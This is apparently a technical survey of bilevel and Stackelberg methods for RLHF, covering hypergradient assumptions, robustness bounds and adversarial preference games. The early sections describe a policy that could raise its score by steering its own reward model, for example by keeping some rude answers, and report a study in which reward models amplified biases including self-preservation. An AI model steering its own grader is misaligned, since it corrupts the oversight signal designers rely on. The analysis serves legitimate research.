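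Foresight sometimes corrects errors perfectly. Suppose people rate true utility directly, and the reward model includes an adjustable constant and minimizes squared error with no other penalty. At the best fit, the model's average score on the policy's answers equals their average true utility. A leader that maximizes its average score from the retrained model therefore maximizes average true utility, even if the model is too simple to fit each answer. In the formula, k(y) is 1 for every answer, so the effective reward is exactly U(y).

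Comparisons do not offer the same protection. Suppose the reward model's only input is an answer's politeness, which is 1 for a polite answer, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a rude one, and its score is b × politeness. Judges compare each of the policy's answers with a neutral answer from the reference policy. They consider polite and neutral answers equally good (true reward 0) and rude answers much worse (true reward −5).

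If the policy gives only polite answers, they win half the time, so b is 0 and the average score is 0. If a quarter of its answers are rude, those lose almost every comparison. The reward model can fit these losses only by giving politeness a positive value, so b rises to 0.50. Polite answers then score 0.50 and rude ones −0.50. This raises the average score to 0.25, even though the average true reward has fallen from 0 to −1.25.

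A leader that maximized its score after retraining would therefore include some rude answers. When all answers are polite, the effective reward of a rude one is +1.97, even though the reward model's score of 0 for it is already too high. Training on a rude answer raises the scores of all the polite answers, and that gain outweighs the loss on the rude one. FPO's simplified correction is −0.49, which would discourage rude answers, because it includes only the effect of training on the answer's own score.

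FPO's protection thus comes partly from its approximations, and a more exact version might be worse for the designer. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this. In the small-network test, the policy's outputs were nearly identical at any given time, so they could not include a mixture of polite and rude answers. The language-model test used only the simplified correction. A designer might also prefer to omit the exact steering term, since it rewards the policy for influencing its own grader.

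### Alignment tampering

A policy can also shift the reward model without foresight. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study what happens when a model's better answers also share an unwanted feature. Judges prefer those answers for their quality, but the comparisons don't record the reason. The reward model therefore learns to score the feature highly too, and training makes it more common in the model's answers.

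To test this, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without the word 79% of the time.

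The reward model nevertheless scored the answer with the word higher in 77% of similar pairs. During training, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%, both with ordinary RLHF and with DPO. In a further test, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 16 sampled answers also amplified nine more serious biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

This has the same structure as the politeness example, with the poor answers in place of the rude ones. Here, though, standard training soon removes the poor answers because they score badly. A leader with exact foresight could have a reason to keep some of them.

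Hahm and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward model from that of the policy's own answers. They used four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. Choosing the best of many answers from the altered policy still made the word more common, because the policy's better answers contained it. When they instead trained ordinary models on the biased comparisons, the word's frequency rose only from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in another. These figures come from different models and from the checkpoint with the highest win rate, but they suggest that the policy's own answers caused most of the rise to 100%.

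Each of five rounds of retraining the reward model added comparisons from the latest trained policy, then restarted policy training from the initial policy. The bias rose almost as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. By the fifth, retraining had largely suppressed it, because both answers in most of the new pairs mentioned AI, so the word no longer predicted which would win. But answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

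FPO would probably do little here. Its correction depends on a gap between the reward model's predictions and the judge's preferences, but in most of these pairs the judge does prefer the answer that mentions AI. Comparing answers of similar quality would address the problem more directly. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The effect does not depend on the model detecting that it is being trained.

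### Games between two policies

Other Stackelberg games also make a policy the leader, but their follower is a second policy whose task is to respond to the first. The judge is fixed, so the leader can't influence it.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer and tries to write one that judges would prefer. The leader tries to maximize the chance that judges still prefer its own answer. This method uses the probability that judges prefer one answer to another instead of a reward, so it can handle circular preferences.

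Suppose 40% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A then beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the leader gives A, the follower's best response is C, and the leader wins 40% of the time. It would win 35% of the time with B and 25% with C, so it should give A.

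The follower must respond optimally to each individual answer rather than to the leader's policy as a whole. Because the follower sees the answer, its task is easier and the leader gains nothing by choosing at random. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one solution when both players have a KL penalty. Without the penalties, the game always has a solution in which neither player randomizes, but it may have several. In their experiments, the follower's revised answers beat those from both RLHF and a method in which two policies move simultaneously. The leader did about as well as the simultaneous method.

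Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the same order of play to look for errors in the judge. They train several preference models, which predict the judgements people would make, and keep them fixed. The follower sees the leader's answer and writes an alternative that maximizes the variance of the models' predictions. The leader tries to give answers that make this difficult. People can then label the comparisons on which the models disagree most.

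With KL penalties, both players have exact solutions of the kind that DPO uses. Suppose the leader can give answer A or B, and the follower has two possible replies to each. The variances are 0.02 and 0.20 after A, and 0.04 and 0.06 after B. If both penalties have weight 0.1 and the reference policies choose evenly, the follower's best response to A is to pick the second reply 86% of the time. The leader gives B 72% of the time because A allows much more disagreement.

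The formula assumes a follower that can represent these probabilities for every answer the leader might give, but the experiments use language models trained by policy gradient. The goal is also only a proxy, because preference models trained on similar data can all make the same wrong prediction, and the follower isn't rewarded for finding such cases. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, the trained policies still found more comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong average prediction than the reference policies did.

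### A policy against a distribution of preferences

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the follower an adversary to protect training against unreliable labels. Its framework, Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO), starts from DPO's implicit rewards. For each comparison, let ξ be the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the other answer's. DPO maximizes the average of log σ(ξ). In SGPO, the follower shifts these gaps by an average distance of at most ε to make that average as low as possible. The policy, as leader, maximizes this worst-case average.

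The follower here is a worst case the designer has imagined, not a real learner, so assuming an exact best response is a choice about how cautious to be. Chu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the set of policies is closed and bounded and rewards change continuously with the policy. They also prove that the chosen policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for the shifted data, is at most 2ε.

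However, another result in the paper undermines the case for using this game. If the gaps can take any value, the follower's best response lowers the average of log σ(ξ) by exactly ε for every policy. This doesn't change which policy is best, so SGPO then produces the same policy as DPO. The advantage over DPO that Chu and colleagues derive can't hold in that case.

The unrestricted game would leave DPO's solution unchanged. Chu and colleagues' practical algorithm behaves differently because it keeps the gaps within a limited range and approximates the loss with straight segments. It also has the model label its own new answers, starting from 2,000 human comparisons. Chu and colleagues report strong results after three rounds, which must come from these additions.

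## Whether the best response is unique and changes smoothly with the reward

A designer can decide how an imagined worst-case follower responds, but not how a policy in training does. The hypergradient requires a best response that is unique and changes smoothly with the reward. A KL penalty ensures this in the three-answer example, but it is much less clear that it does so for a neural network.

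### Ties and jumps

In the three-answer example, the rewards for A and C stay at 0 and 2 while B's reward rises past C's. The table gives the probability of B under the best response.

| B's reward | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
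| 2.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Without a penalty, the derivative is either zero or undefined, so it is never useful to the leader. With a penalty, the slope is π(B) × (1 − π(B)) / β, which is at most 1/(4β). This maximum is 0.5 for β = 0.5 and 25 for β = 0.01. For β = 0.01, the response is smooth in principle, but a leader who changes the reward in steps of 0.1 would still see a jump.

When B and C tie, a small KL penalty gives B 90% of the probability because the reference policy chooses B nine times as often as C. As β shrinks to zero, the penalty still splits ties in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities, a rule that is neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

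In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves a general version for tasks with many steps and no penalty. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value Q\* changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), but the optimal policy may not be stable. If the best action is unique in every situation, and stays unique for all nearby rewards, the optimal policy is continuous in the reward. For a language model, which picks from a finite vocabulary, this means that the policy does not change at all until a tie occurs.

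At a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the policy jump. The proof raises the value of one tied action by ε, then finds a reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ). If the policy originally chose evenly among m tied actions, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to that action, which is 90% when m = 10.

A reward based only on the final answer to a maths problem gives every correct solution the same score, however long or unreadable it is. Such exact ties would be rare if rewards were arbitrary real numbers. Xu points out that designers can make use of the ties, since a small bonus for brevity or format decides among the tied solutions. Xu also attributes deceptive reasoning and failures to follow instructions to jumps in the best response. The theorems concern exact optima, so they show how a jump could cause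 these failures, but not that one did.

Xu also proves that an entropy bonus restores continuity, at the cost of a more random policy. For a single answer with a KL penalty, the size of the effect follows from the formula for the best response. If the reward changes by ε × h(y), then

rate of change of the average of k(y), per unit of ε = covariance of k and h / β

for any quantity k. Taking k to be 1 on some group of answers and 0 elsewhere shows that changing every reward by at most ε moves at most ε/(2β) of the probability. An error of 0.1 in the reward moves at most 10% of it when β = 0.5. When β = 0.01 the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing.

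### PARL's condition on a softmax policy

The hypergradient in PARL contains the inverse of the Hessian H. To justify it, Chakraborty and colleagues make an assumption about the follower's return J, which has three parts. J must have a single optimum. Every eigenvalue of H must stay a fixed distance away from zero, so that J curves in every direction. And J must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which says that for some constant c > 0

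squared length of the gradient ≥ c × (best return − current return)

The PL condition rules out places where the gradient vanishes although the policy could still improve.

An appendix to the paper argues that softmax policies meet the assumption. The policy in the three-answer example, with one adjustable score θ(y) per answer, is the simplest softmax policy. Adding the same number c to every score leaves it unchanged, and therefore

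J(θ + c·1) = J(θ) for every c, which implies H·1 = 0

where 1 is the vector of ones. So H has an eigenvalue of zero everywhere, and any optimum belongs to a whole line of optima. A KL penalty does not change this. With β = 0.5 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the Hessian at the best response is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.122 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| B | 0.067 | −0.108 | 0.041 |
| C | 0.055 | 0.041 | −0.096 |

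Each row sums to zero, and the eigenvalues are −0.19, −0.14 and 0.

The appendix describes each action by a list of features and requires the matrix built from those features to be invertible. In this example that matrix is the identity, which is invertible, but H is not. The curvature depends on how the features vary around their average under the policy, and they do not vary in the direction 1.

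Fixing A's score at zero repairs this particular failure because it removes the flat direction without removing any policy. Using the log-odds as the only parameter had the same effect in the two-answer example. With the score fixed and the KL penalty included, the Hessian at the optimum is invertible.

But PARL's lower level has no penalty. Suppose two answers have rewards of 0 and 1, and let p be the probability of the better one. The gradient with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which reaches zero only as the log-odds go to infinity, so there is no finite optimum at which to take a derivative. The PL condition requires p²(1 − p) ≥ c for some constant c > 0, but the left side has no positive lower bound. It is 0.009 at p = 0.1, about 0.0001 at p = 0.01 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The second derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), is zero at p = 0.5. All three parts of the assumption fail,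 so the convergence theorem does not cover the softmax policies that the appendix gives as its main example.

### Taking the derivative in policy space

A defender of hypergradients can reply that the leader's objective depends on the policy, not on the parameters that produce it. With an entropy bonus or KL penalty, the best policy is unique even if many parameter settings produce it.

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, turn this reply into an algorithm. Their follower has finitely many situations and actions and an entropy bonus of weight τ. Differentiating the formula for its best response gives

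∇ₓ log π(a | s) = (∇ₓQ(s, a) − ∇ₓV(s)) / τ

Here ∇ₓV(s) is the average discounted total of ∇ₓr when the learner follows the best response from situation s onwards, and ∇ₓQ(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a. Both can be estimated from ordinary samples.

These derivatives always exist, because the derivation inverts the matrix I − γP, which is invertible whenever γ is below 1. Here P holds the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the best response. Yang and colleagues need only boundedness and smoothness conditions on the reward and the leader's objective, and they make no assumption about the curvature of J.

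In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the same calculation shows that increasing B's reward from 1 raises B's probability at an initial rate of 0.43 per unit of reward and lowers those of A and C at rates of 0.27 and 0.16. The calculation works even though the 3 × 3 Hessian is singular, because it doesn't use the Hessian's inverse.

The factor 1/τ also multiplies the sampling error in Q and V, so a weaker bonus requires more data for the same accuracy.

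The larger gap is that the argument treats the policy as a table in which every probability can change freely, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for many answers and prompts. The penalized objective has one peak over all possible policies, but it can have several over the policies a network can produce.

Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy illustrates how the best response can change with the reward. It gives three answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. In this example, the policy starts at θ = 0, with a KL penalty of weight 0.25. The first answer has a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. The table gives the probability of the second answer as its reward rises.

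| Second answer's reward | Best response among all policies | One-parameter policy, trained from θ = 0 | One-parameter policy, trained from the previous row's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unrestricted response changes gradually. The one-parameter policy cannot make both of the first two answers common, so its objective has one peak where it nearly always gives the first answer and another where it nearly always gives the second. Its best response jumps when the two answers' rewards are equal, despite the penalty. If training continues from the previous policy in small gradient steps, the policy stays at the first peak until the second answer's reward is almost twice the first's. The second derivative is nonzero at both peaks before the jump, so an invertible Hessian does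 not prevent it.

Large networks are far more flexible than this, and a large network could easily give high probability to two different answers to the same prompt. Conflicts between prompts seem more likely to produce separate peaks, for example when improving behaviour on one kind of request worsens behaviour on another. We can't tell from the theory for tables how often this happens.

Yang and colleagues tested a version of their method, SoBiRL, with neural networks on three Atari games and three simulated robots. Its average score was higher than Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method achieved on all six, for example 8,460 against 6,125 on BeamRider. It also beat HPGD, another method that avoids second derivatives, on five of the six, though often by less than the variation between runs.

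But on BeamRider, SoBiRL's reward model predicted only about 54% of preferences correctly, compared with 85% for the 2017 method. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm exploring for rewards that train better policies. But the leader's objective was to predict the preferences, and 54% is barely better than guessing. Part of the gap could arise because pairs of clips from a more consistent policy may be harder to tell apart. Even so, the higher scores are weak evidence that the algorithm was following the derivative of its stated objective.

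### What the theorems for neural networks assume

The table below is based on the comparison table in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (July 2026). As before, ε is the target for the squared hypergradient.

| Work | Setting | Main condition on the response | Reward updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | continuous | unique optimum, invertible Hessian | ε⁻¹ | not given |
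| Yang and colleagues | finite | entropy bonus | ε⁻¹·⁵ | ε⁻³·⁵ |
| Gaur and colleagues | continuous | PL condition on a mixture of both objectives | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻³ |
| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | continuous | PL condition on the follower, invertible Hessian at one optimum | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻² |

Halving ε multiplies the sample bound by about 11 in Yang and colleagues' paper, 8 in Gaur and colleagues' paper and 4 in the 2026 paper. The faster rates depend on conditions that are harder to check, so these figures don't show which method is better.

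Gaur and colleagues apply the PL condition to the follower's return combined with a small multiple of the leader's objective. A change in the leader's objective can therefore break the condition even if the follower's problem stays the same. They also assume that every action's probability stays above a fixed floor, which excludes the probabilities near zero where the two-answer example violates the PL condition. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the floor cannot be higher than 0.00001, and constants that depend on it could be very large.

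The 2026 paper applies the PL condition to the follower alone. It also assumes that, for every reward the algorithm visits, at least one optimum has an invertible Hessian. That optimum then moves smoothly when the reward changes slightly. The paper presents this assumption as much weaker than requiring a unique optimum, since other optima may exist elsewhere.

Together, though, the two conditions imply that the optimum is unique. An optimum with an invertible Hessian is isolated from any others. If the parameters can take any value, having two isolated optima means there is also a point where the gradient is zero but the return is below its maximum, and the PL condition rules out such points. In the one-parameter example, θ = 0 is such a point when the first two rewards are equal. The proof in the 2026 paper also relies on a growth condition that the paper defines only for functions with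 a unique minimum.

Assuming an invertible Hessian is also unrealistic for a language model. In a transformer, the standard architecture, doubling an attention head's value weights and halving its output weights leaves every output of the model unchanged. J is therefore flat in that direction at every optimum. As with the constant in the softmax, moving in this direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a theorem about output probabilities might avoid the problem, but the 2026 theorem is about parameters.

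The paper allows for a network that cannot represent the unrestricted best response. Its final bound includes the resulting gaps in the log-probabilities and in their derivatives. In the one-parameter example, the gap in the log-probabilities is about 0.5 when the second reward is 1.1, and more training would not reduce it.

### How training chooses among many optima

Some flat directions do affect behaviour. Suppose a policy's log-odds of giving B rather than A are w₁ + w₂ on the training prompts and w₁ on a kind of prompt that never appears in training. Both parameters start at zero, B's reward is 1, A's is 0, and β = 0.5. Any pair with w₁ + w₂ = 2 is then a best response.

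Ordinary gradient steps change both parameters equally and end at (1, 1), which gives B 73% of the time on the new prompts. An optimizer that adjusts only w₁ ends at (2, 0), which gives B 88% of the time. Both are exact best responses and agree on every training prompt, so the KL penalty on those prompts is the same for both. The implicit formula doesn't determine the derivative of the response either, because it requires only that the two parameters' derivatives sum to 2. If the leader's objective depends on the new prompts, each choice of derivatives gives a different hypergradient.

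*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation, which is common when a model has more parameters than the data can determine. By default, the paper uses the smallest derivative that fits the formula, here (1, 1). Practical methods often approximate the inverse Hessian with the first few terms of a series. The paper shows that this approximation works roughly like adding a small amount of curvature in every direction, so the estimate largely ignores directions in which the follower's objective is nearly flat.

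They also compare two ways of training the follower at the lower level. A cold start returns to the same initial parameters after every change by the leader, while a warm start continues from the follower's latest parameters. If the follower's objective is strongly convex, both reach the same optimum when training runs to convergence. If the objective is a quadratic with a flat bottom, a cold start ends at the optimum nearest to the initial parameters, but a warm start can end at a different one.

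In the experiments, the leader chose a tiny synthetic training set, and the follower was an image classifier trained on it. The leader's goal was for the classifier to be accurate on the original images. The table shows that accuracy with a single synthetic image, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Procedure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 17.6% |
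| Warm start | 90.8% | 50.3% |
| Warm start, then a new classifier trained on the final image | 12.9% | 10.2% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so the new classifier did little better than guessing. The warm-started classifier had learned from every image the leader tried, and the last image alone contained very little of that information.

The same could happen in reward learning. SoBiRL, like many methods that alternate between reward and policy updates, starts each round of policy training from the previous policy. A policy can then look good because of rewards that the leader has since discarded. Training a fresh copy of the reference policy on the final reward would test for this. Vicol and colleagues used small classifiers, so their results don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

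### Finding the best reward can be intractable

The leader's problem can still be hard when the best response is unique and smooth. The guarantees in the table are only for reaching a small hypergradient, where small changes to the reward would barely help. A short construction shows why we can't expect an efficient algorithm to find the best reward in general.

The leader's problem can be NP-hard even when each of n prompts has only two possible answers. Suppose the leader chooses a number xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each prompt, which sets the rewards of its answers to xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. The follower picks the answer with the higher reward and earns max(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). The leader maximizes the sum of these rewards, which reaches n only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. The leader's choices must also satisfy linear constraints such as x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1, which for values of 0 and 1 means "x₁ is true, or x₂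 is false, or x₃ is true". Deciding whether the leader can reach n is then the same as deciding whether all these statements can hold at once. This is the 3-SAT problem, which no algorithm can solve in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP.

A KL penalty towards an even choice doesn't help. The follower's average reward for prompt i becomes

1/2 + (uᵢ/2) × tanh(uᵢ/(2β)), where uᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1

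This is still highest only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The follower now has a unique best response that is differentiable everywhere, but the leader's problem is still NP-hard. Smoothness lets the leader improve the reward locally, but the result may still be far from the best reward.

Without such structure, even local guarantees are in doubt. Gaur and colleagues, citing a 2021 result by Daskalakis and colleagues, say that bilevel problems with a non-convex lower level are intractable without further assumptions, even when the two players have exactly opposed objectives. This is why the theorems for neural networks need something like the PL condition. Neural network training often succeeds on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but a guarantee for language models still has to use some property of language models, and nobody has yet shown which one.

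### A test for large models

The covariance formula gives a prediction that researchers could check without access to any Hessian. Choose a measurable feature h(y) of an answer, such as whether it contains a list, and add ε × h(y) to the reward. If training returns the penalized best response, then

change in the average of h ≈ ε × variance of h / β

with the variance taken under the policy trained on the original reward. In the three-answer example, let h be 1 for B and 0 otherwise. Raising B's reward by 0.1 should raise its probability by 0.043, and the exact change is 0.045.

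For a language model, researchers would train from the same reference policy with several values of ε, including zero, and repeat each run with different random seeds. If the change in h is proportional to ε and matches the formula, the hypergradient describes that training run well. If the change is proportional to ε but doesn't match the formula, the response is smooth but is not the unrestricted best response. A change that stays large as ε shrinks would indicate a jump. If runs with ε = 0 differ widely, the reward doesn't determine a unique response. Measuring the same feature on prompts outside the training set would also reveal choices like the one between (1, 1) and (2, 0).

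Xu reports perturbation experiments with several rewards as support for the theory of jumps. One needs perturbations of several sizes to tell a jump from a steep slope and to check the slope against the formula.

A theorem could settle this question more generally by bounding how much the output probabilities change per unit change in the reward when a given optimizer starts from the reference policy. The bound would have to hold for networks in which many parameter settings produce the same outputs, and it would be useful only if it did not grow with the number of parameters.

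## What a nearly optimal response can cost the leader

Even if the best response is unique and smooth, real training stops short of it, and the leader needs to know how much this lowers its own payoff. A nearly optimal follower can still leave the leader with much less than it planned for, because the shortfall is measured on the follower's objective, which can differ greatly from the leader's.

Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B, with no penalty. The reward is 1 for A and 0.999 for B, while the leader values A at 1 and B at 0. The best response is to always give A. A policy that always gives B falls short by only 0.001, but the leader gets nothing. Moving B's reward closer to 1 makes the follower's shortfall as small as we like without improving the leader's result. Wang therefore tracks the leader's and follower's shortfalls separately, and does not claim that a small follower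 shortfall limits the leader's loss.

### Ties and tolerances

If both rewards are exactly 1, the optimistic convention gives the leader 1 and the pessimistic convention gives it 0. An optimistic leader therefore has no protection against a near-tie. The optimistic convention is popular partly because it is easier to compute. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), an optimistic problem can be reduced to a single level under suitable conditions. A pessimistic leader must find the worst of the follower's best responses to each of its choices, which in effect adds a third level.

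Numerical tolerance alone can also create a tie. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) gives an example in which the follower has only one best response if it satisfies its constraints exactly. If the constraints may be off by 2 to the power −2ⁿ⁻¹, two of the follower's variables can take arbitrary values, and the optimistic and pessimistic solutions have to be distinguished. For n = 7, that tolerance is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, far smaller than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic.

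### Leaving a margin for error

In the example with A and B, the leader can easily fix the problem by lowering B's reward to 0. A policy within 0.001 of the optimum can then give B at most 0.1% of the time. This fix is less attractive if changing the reward has side effects.

Suppose the learner's reward is 0.2 for B and b for A, where the leader chooses b between 0 and 1. Raising b makes A less useful to the leader, so A is worth 1 − b to it, and B is worth nothing. An optimistic leader sets b = 0.2 and expects 0.8. A pessimistic leader needs b slightly above 0.2, and any such b could be a little lower, so again it has no best choice. *A Perturbed Value-Function-Based Interior-Point Method for Perturbed Pessimistic Bilevel Problems* (2024) describes a common workaround, which is to guard against every response within some ε of the optimum.

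Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study this idea for games with finitely many actions. Their leader maximizes

worst payoff over all responses that give the follower more than (its best payoff − δ)

In the bonus example, the leader sets b = 0.2 + δ. B then falls exactly δ short, so the words "more than" rule it out, and the leader earns 0.8 − δ. For δ = 0.01 it earns 0.79, whereas a bonus of 0.2 could have left it with 0. If responses exactly δ short also counted, the leader would again need a slightly larger bonus and have no best choice. Gan and colleagues prove that their version always has a solution.

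How much payoff the leader gives up for this protection depends on how strongly it can favour each of the follower's actions. Each action has a widest margin by which some leader strategy can make it the follower's best choice. The smallest of these margins is the inducibility gap, Δ. In the example, a bonus of 1 puts A ahead by 0.8 and a bonus of 0 puts B ahead by 0.2, so Δ = 0.2. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, robustness lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ.

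To prove this, Gan and colleagues mix the leader's ordinary strategy with a small share of the strategy that most favours the desired action. For δ = 0.01, the second strategy gets a weight of 0.01/0.2 = 5%. The average bonus becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, so the leader earns 0.76, and its loss is within the guaranteed limit of 0.05. Once δ reaches Δ, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly as δ grows.

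A leader can lose payoff by ignoring the follower's errors or by assuming the worst. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both the ordinary Stackelberg strategy and a strategy chosen to guard against any response fall at least 1/4 short of the robust strategy's payoff. A leader can compute an ordinary Stackelberg strategy efficiently, but finding a strategy within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff is NP-hard, where n is the number of follower actions.

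A less demanding option is to protect only the most important requirements. In one version of *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019), the leader's constraints must hold for every near-optimal response, but its objective is evaluated at the optimistic response. A designer could use this to enforce a safety limit while accepting some uncertainty about performance.

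For language models, Δ is hard to interpret. If the leader could set every answer's reward separately between 0 and 1, Δ would be 1 and the leader would lose little by creating a margin. But a reward model gives nearly the same score to two texts that differ by a comma, so Δ is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. The bound is too pessimistic when the leader also values the two texts equally, because the leader then loses nothing if the learner picks one over the other.

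### Random errors cost more

Gan and colleagues' follower picks a single action, but a language model gives different answers with different probabilities. This makes the worst case more expensive. In the bonus example, let m = b − 0.2 be A's lead over B. A policy that gives B with probability q falls short by q × m, so an allowance of δ permits q = δ/m. The leader's payoff is then

(1 − δ/m) × (0.8 − m)

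A larger lead makes B rarer but also makes A less valuable. The best compromise is m = √(0.8δ).

| Follower's allowed shortfall δ | Leader's guarantee, single action | Leader's guarantee, random policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.760 | 0.482 |
| 0.01 | 0.790 | 0.631 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7999 | 0.782 |

Reducing the shortfall from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the leader's loss from the random policy only about tenfold, from 0.17 to 0.018. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove that this pattern is general. Under mild conditions, the leader loses at most an amount proportional to δ if the follower takes a single action, and at most an amount proportional to √δ if the follower randomizes. They also give an example in which the √δ bound cannot be improved.

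Favourable errors help much less. With δ = 0.01, the leader could lower the bonus to 0.19 and the policy might still give A, but the leader would gain only 0.01.

### The square-root bound under a penalty

In these examples the follower can change its policy a lot at almost no cost to itself. A KL penalty makes large changes more expensive. For regularized problems with finitely many situations and actions, Shen and colleagues prove

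|f\* − f\*(ε)| ≤ L × √(ε/τ)

Here f\* is the leader's best value with an exact follower, and f\*(ε) is its best value when the policy may fall short of optimal by up to ε. The regularization weight is τ, which is β for a KL penalty. Moving the policy's probabilities by a distance d changes the leader's payoff by at most L × d. The shortfall ε is the Bellman gap from their penalty method. This gap is never larger than the shortfall in the penalized return, so the bound also holds with that shortfall as ε.

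The proof uses the curvature that the regularization adds to the follower's objective. Because of this curvature, a policy at distance d from the best response scores at least τd² below it. A policy that scores ε below the best response is therefore at most √(ε/τ) away from it, and multiplying this distance by L gives the bound.

For L = 1 and ε = τ = 0.01, the bound is 1. If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, they can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 with the same L and τ would require ε to be at most 0.0001.

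In the theorem's f\*(ε), the leader chooses the policy as well as the reward, so the error is in the leader's favour. The distance argument also limits unfavourable errors, which matter more here. The printed proof appears to omit a factor when there are several situations. The Bellman gap averages over them, so a situation with probability ρ contributes curvature of only ρτ. The general bound therefore needs ε/(τρ) instead of ε/τ, where ρ is the smallest of these probabilities. With 100 equally likely prompts, this makes the bound ten times larger, unless the leader's payoff is also an average over the prompts, in which case L is smaller.

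In the three-answer example, the leader's loss comes close to the bound. With β = 0.5, the best response gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, for an average reward of 0.83. A policy with probabilities 0.516, 0.296 and 0.188 has a penalized objective only 0.01 lower, at 0.36 instead of 0.37, but its average reward is 0.67. The leader loses 0.16, and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.20.

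Another policy with nearly the same shortfall gives the three answers with probabilities 0.47, 0.23 and 0.30, and still averages 0.83. The damage depends on whether the error lowers the leader's payoff or just moves probability between answers that balance out. For small ε, the worst loss is about

√(2 × ε × variance / β)

where the variance is that of the leader's payoff under the best response.

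For a KL penalty, we can also derive a bound that doesn't depend on L. The derivation of the best-response formula showed that the shortfall of any policy π equals β × KL(π, π\*). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL, then limits the leader's loss to √(ε/(2β)) when the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts. With ε = β = 0.01, it allows a loss of 0.71, which is better than 1 but still very large.

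A larger β tightens all these bounds, and in Garrido-Merchán's version of RLHF the designer chooses both β and the reward. But in the three-answer example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 shrinks the bounds by only about 30% and lowers the average reward under the best response from 0.83 to 0.32.

### Followers that learn over repeated play

Another approach is to model the follower as a learner that plays the same game many times. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines the learner's regret as the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff it received. A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

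Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can earn nearly its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is what the leader would earn by committing once against an exact follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader repeats its best commitment, altered slightly so that the desired response is better for the learner than any other by a fixed margin. The learner loses that margin each time it responds differently, so it can't do so often. The proof assumes that the learner has no redundant action, meaning one that another action or mixture of actions always matches or beats.

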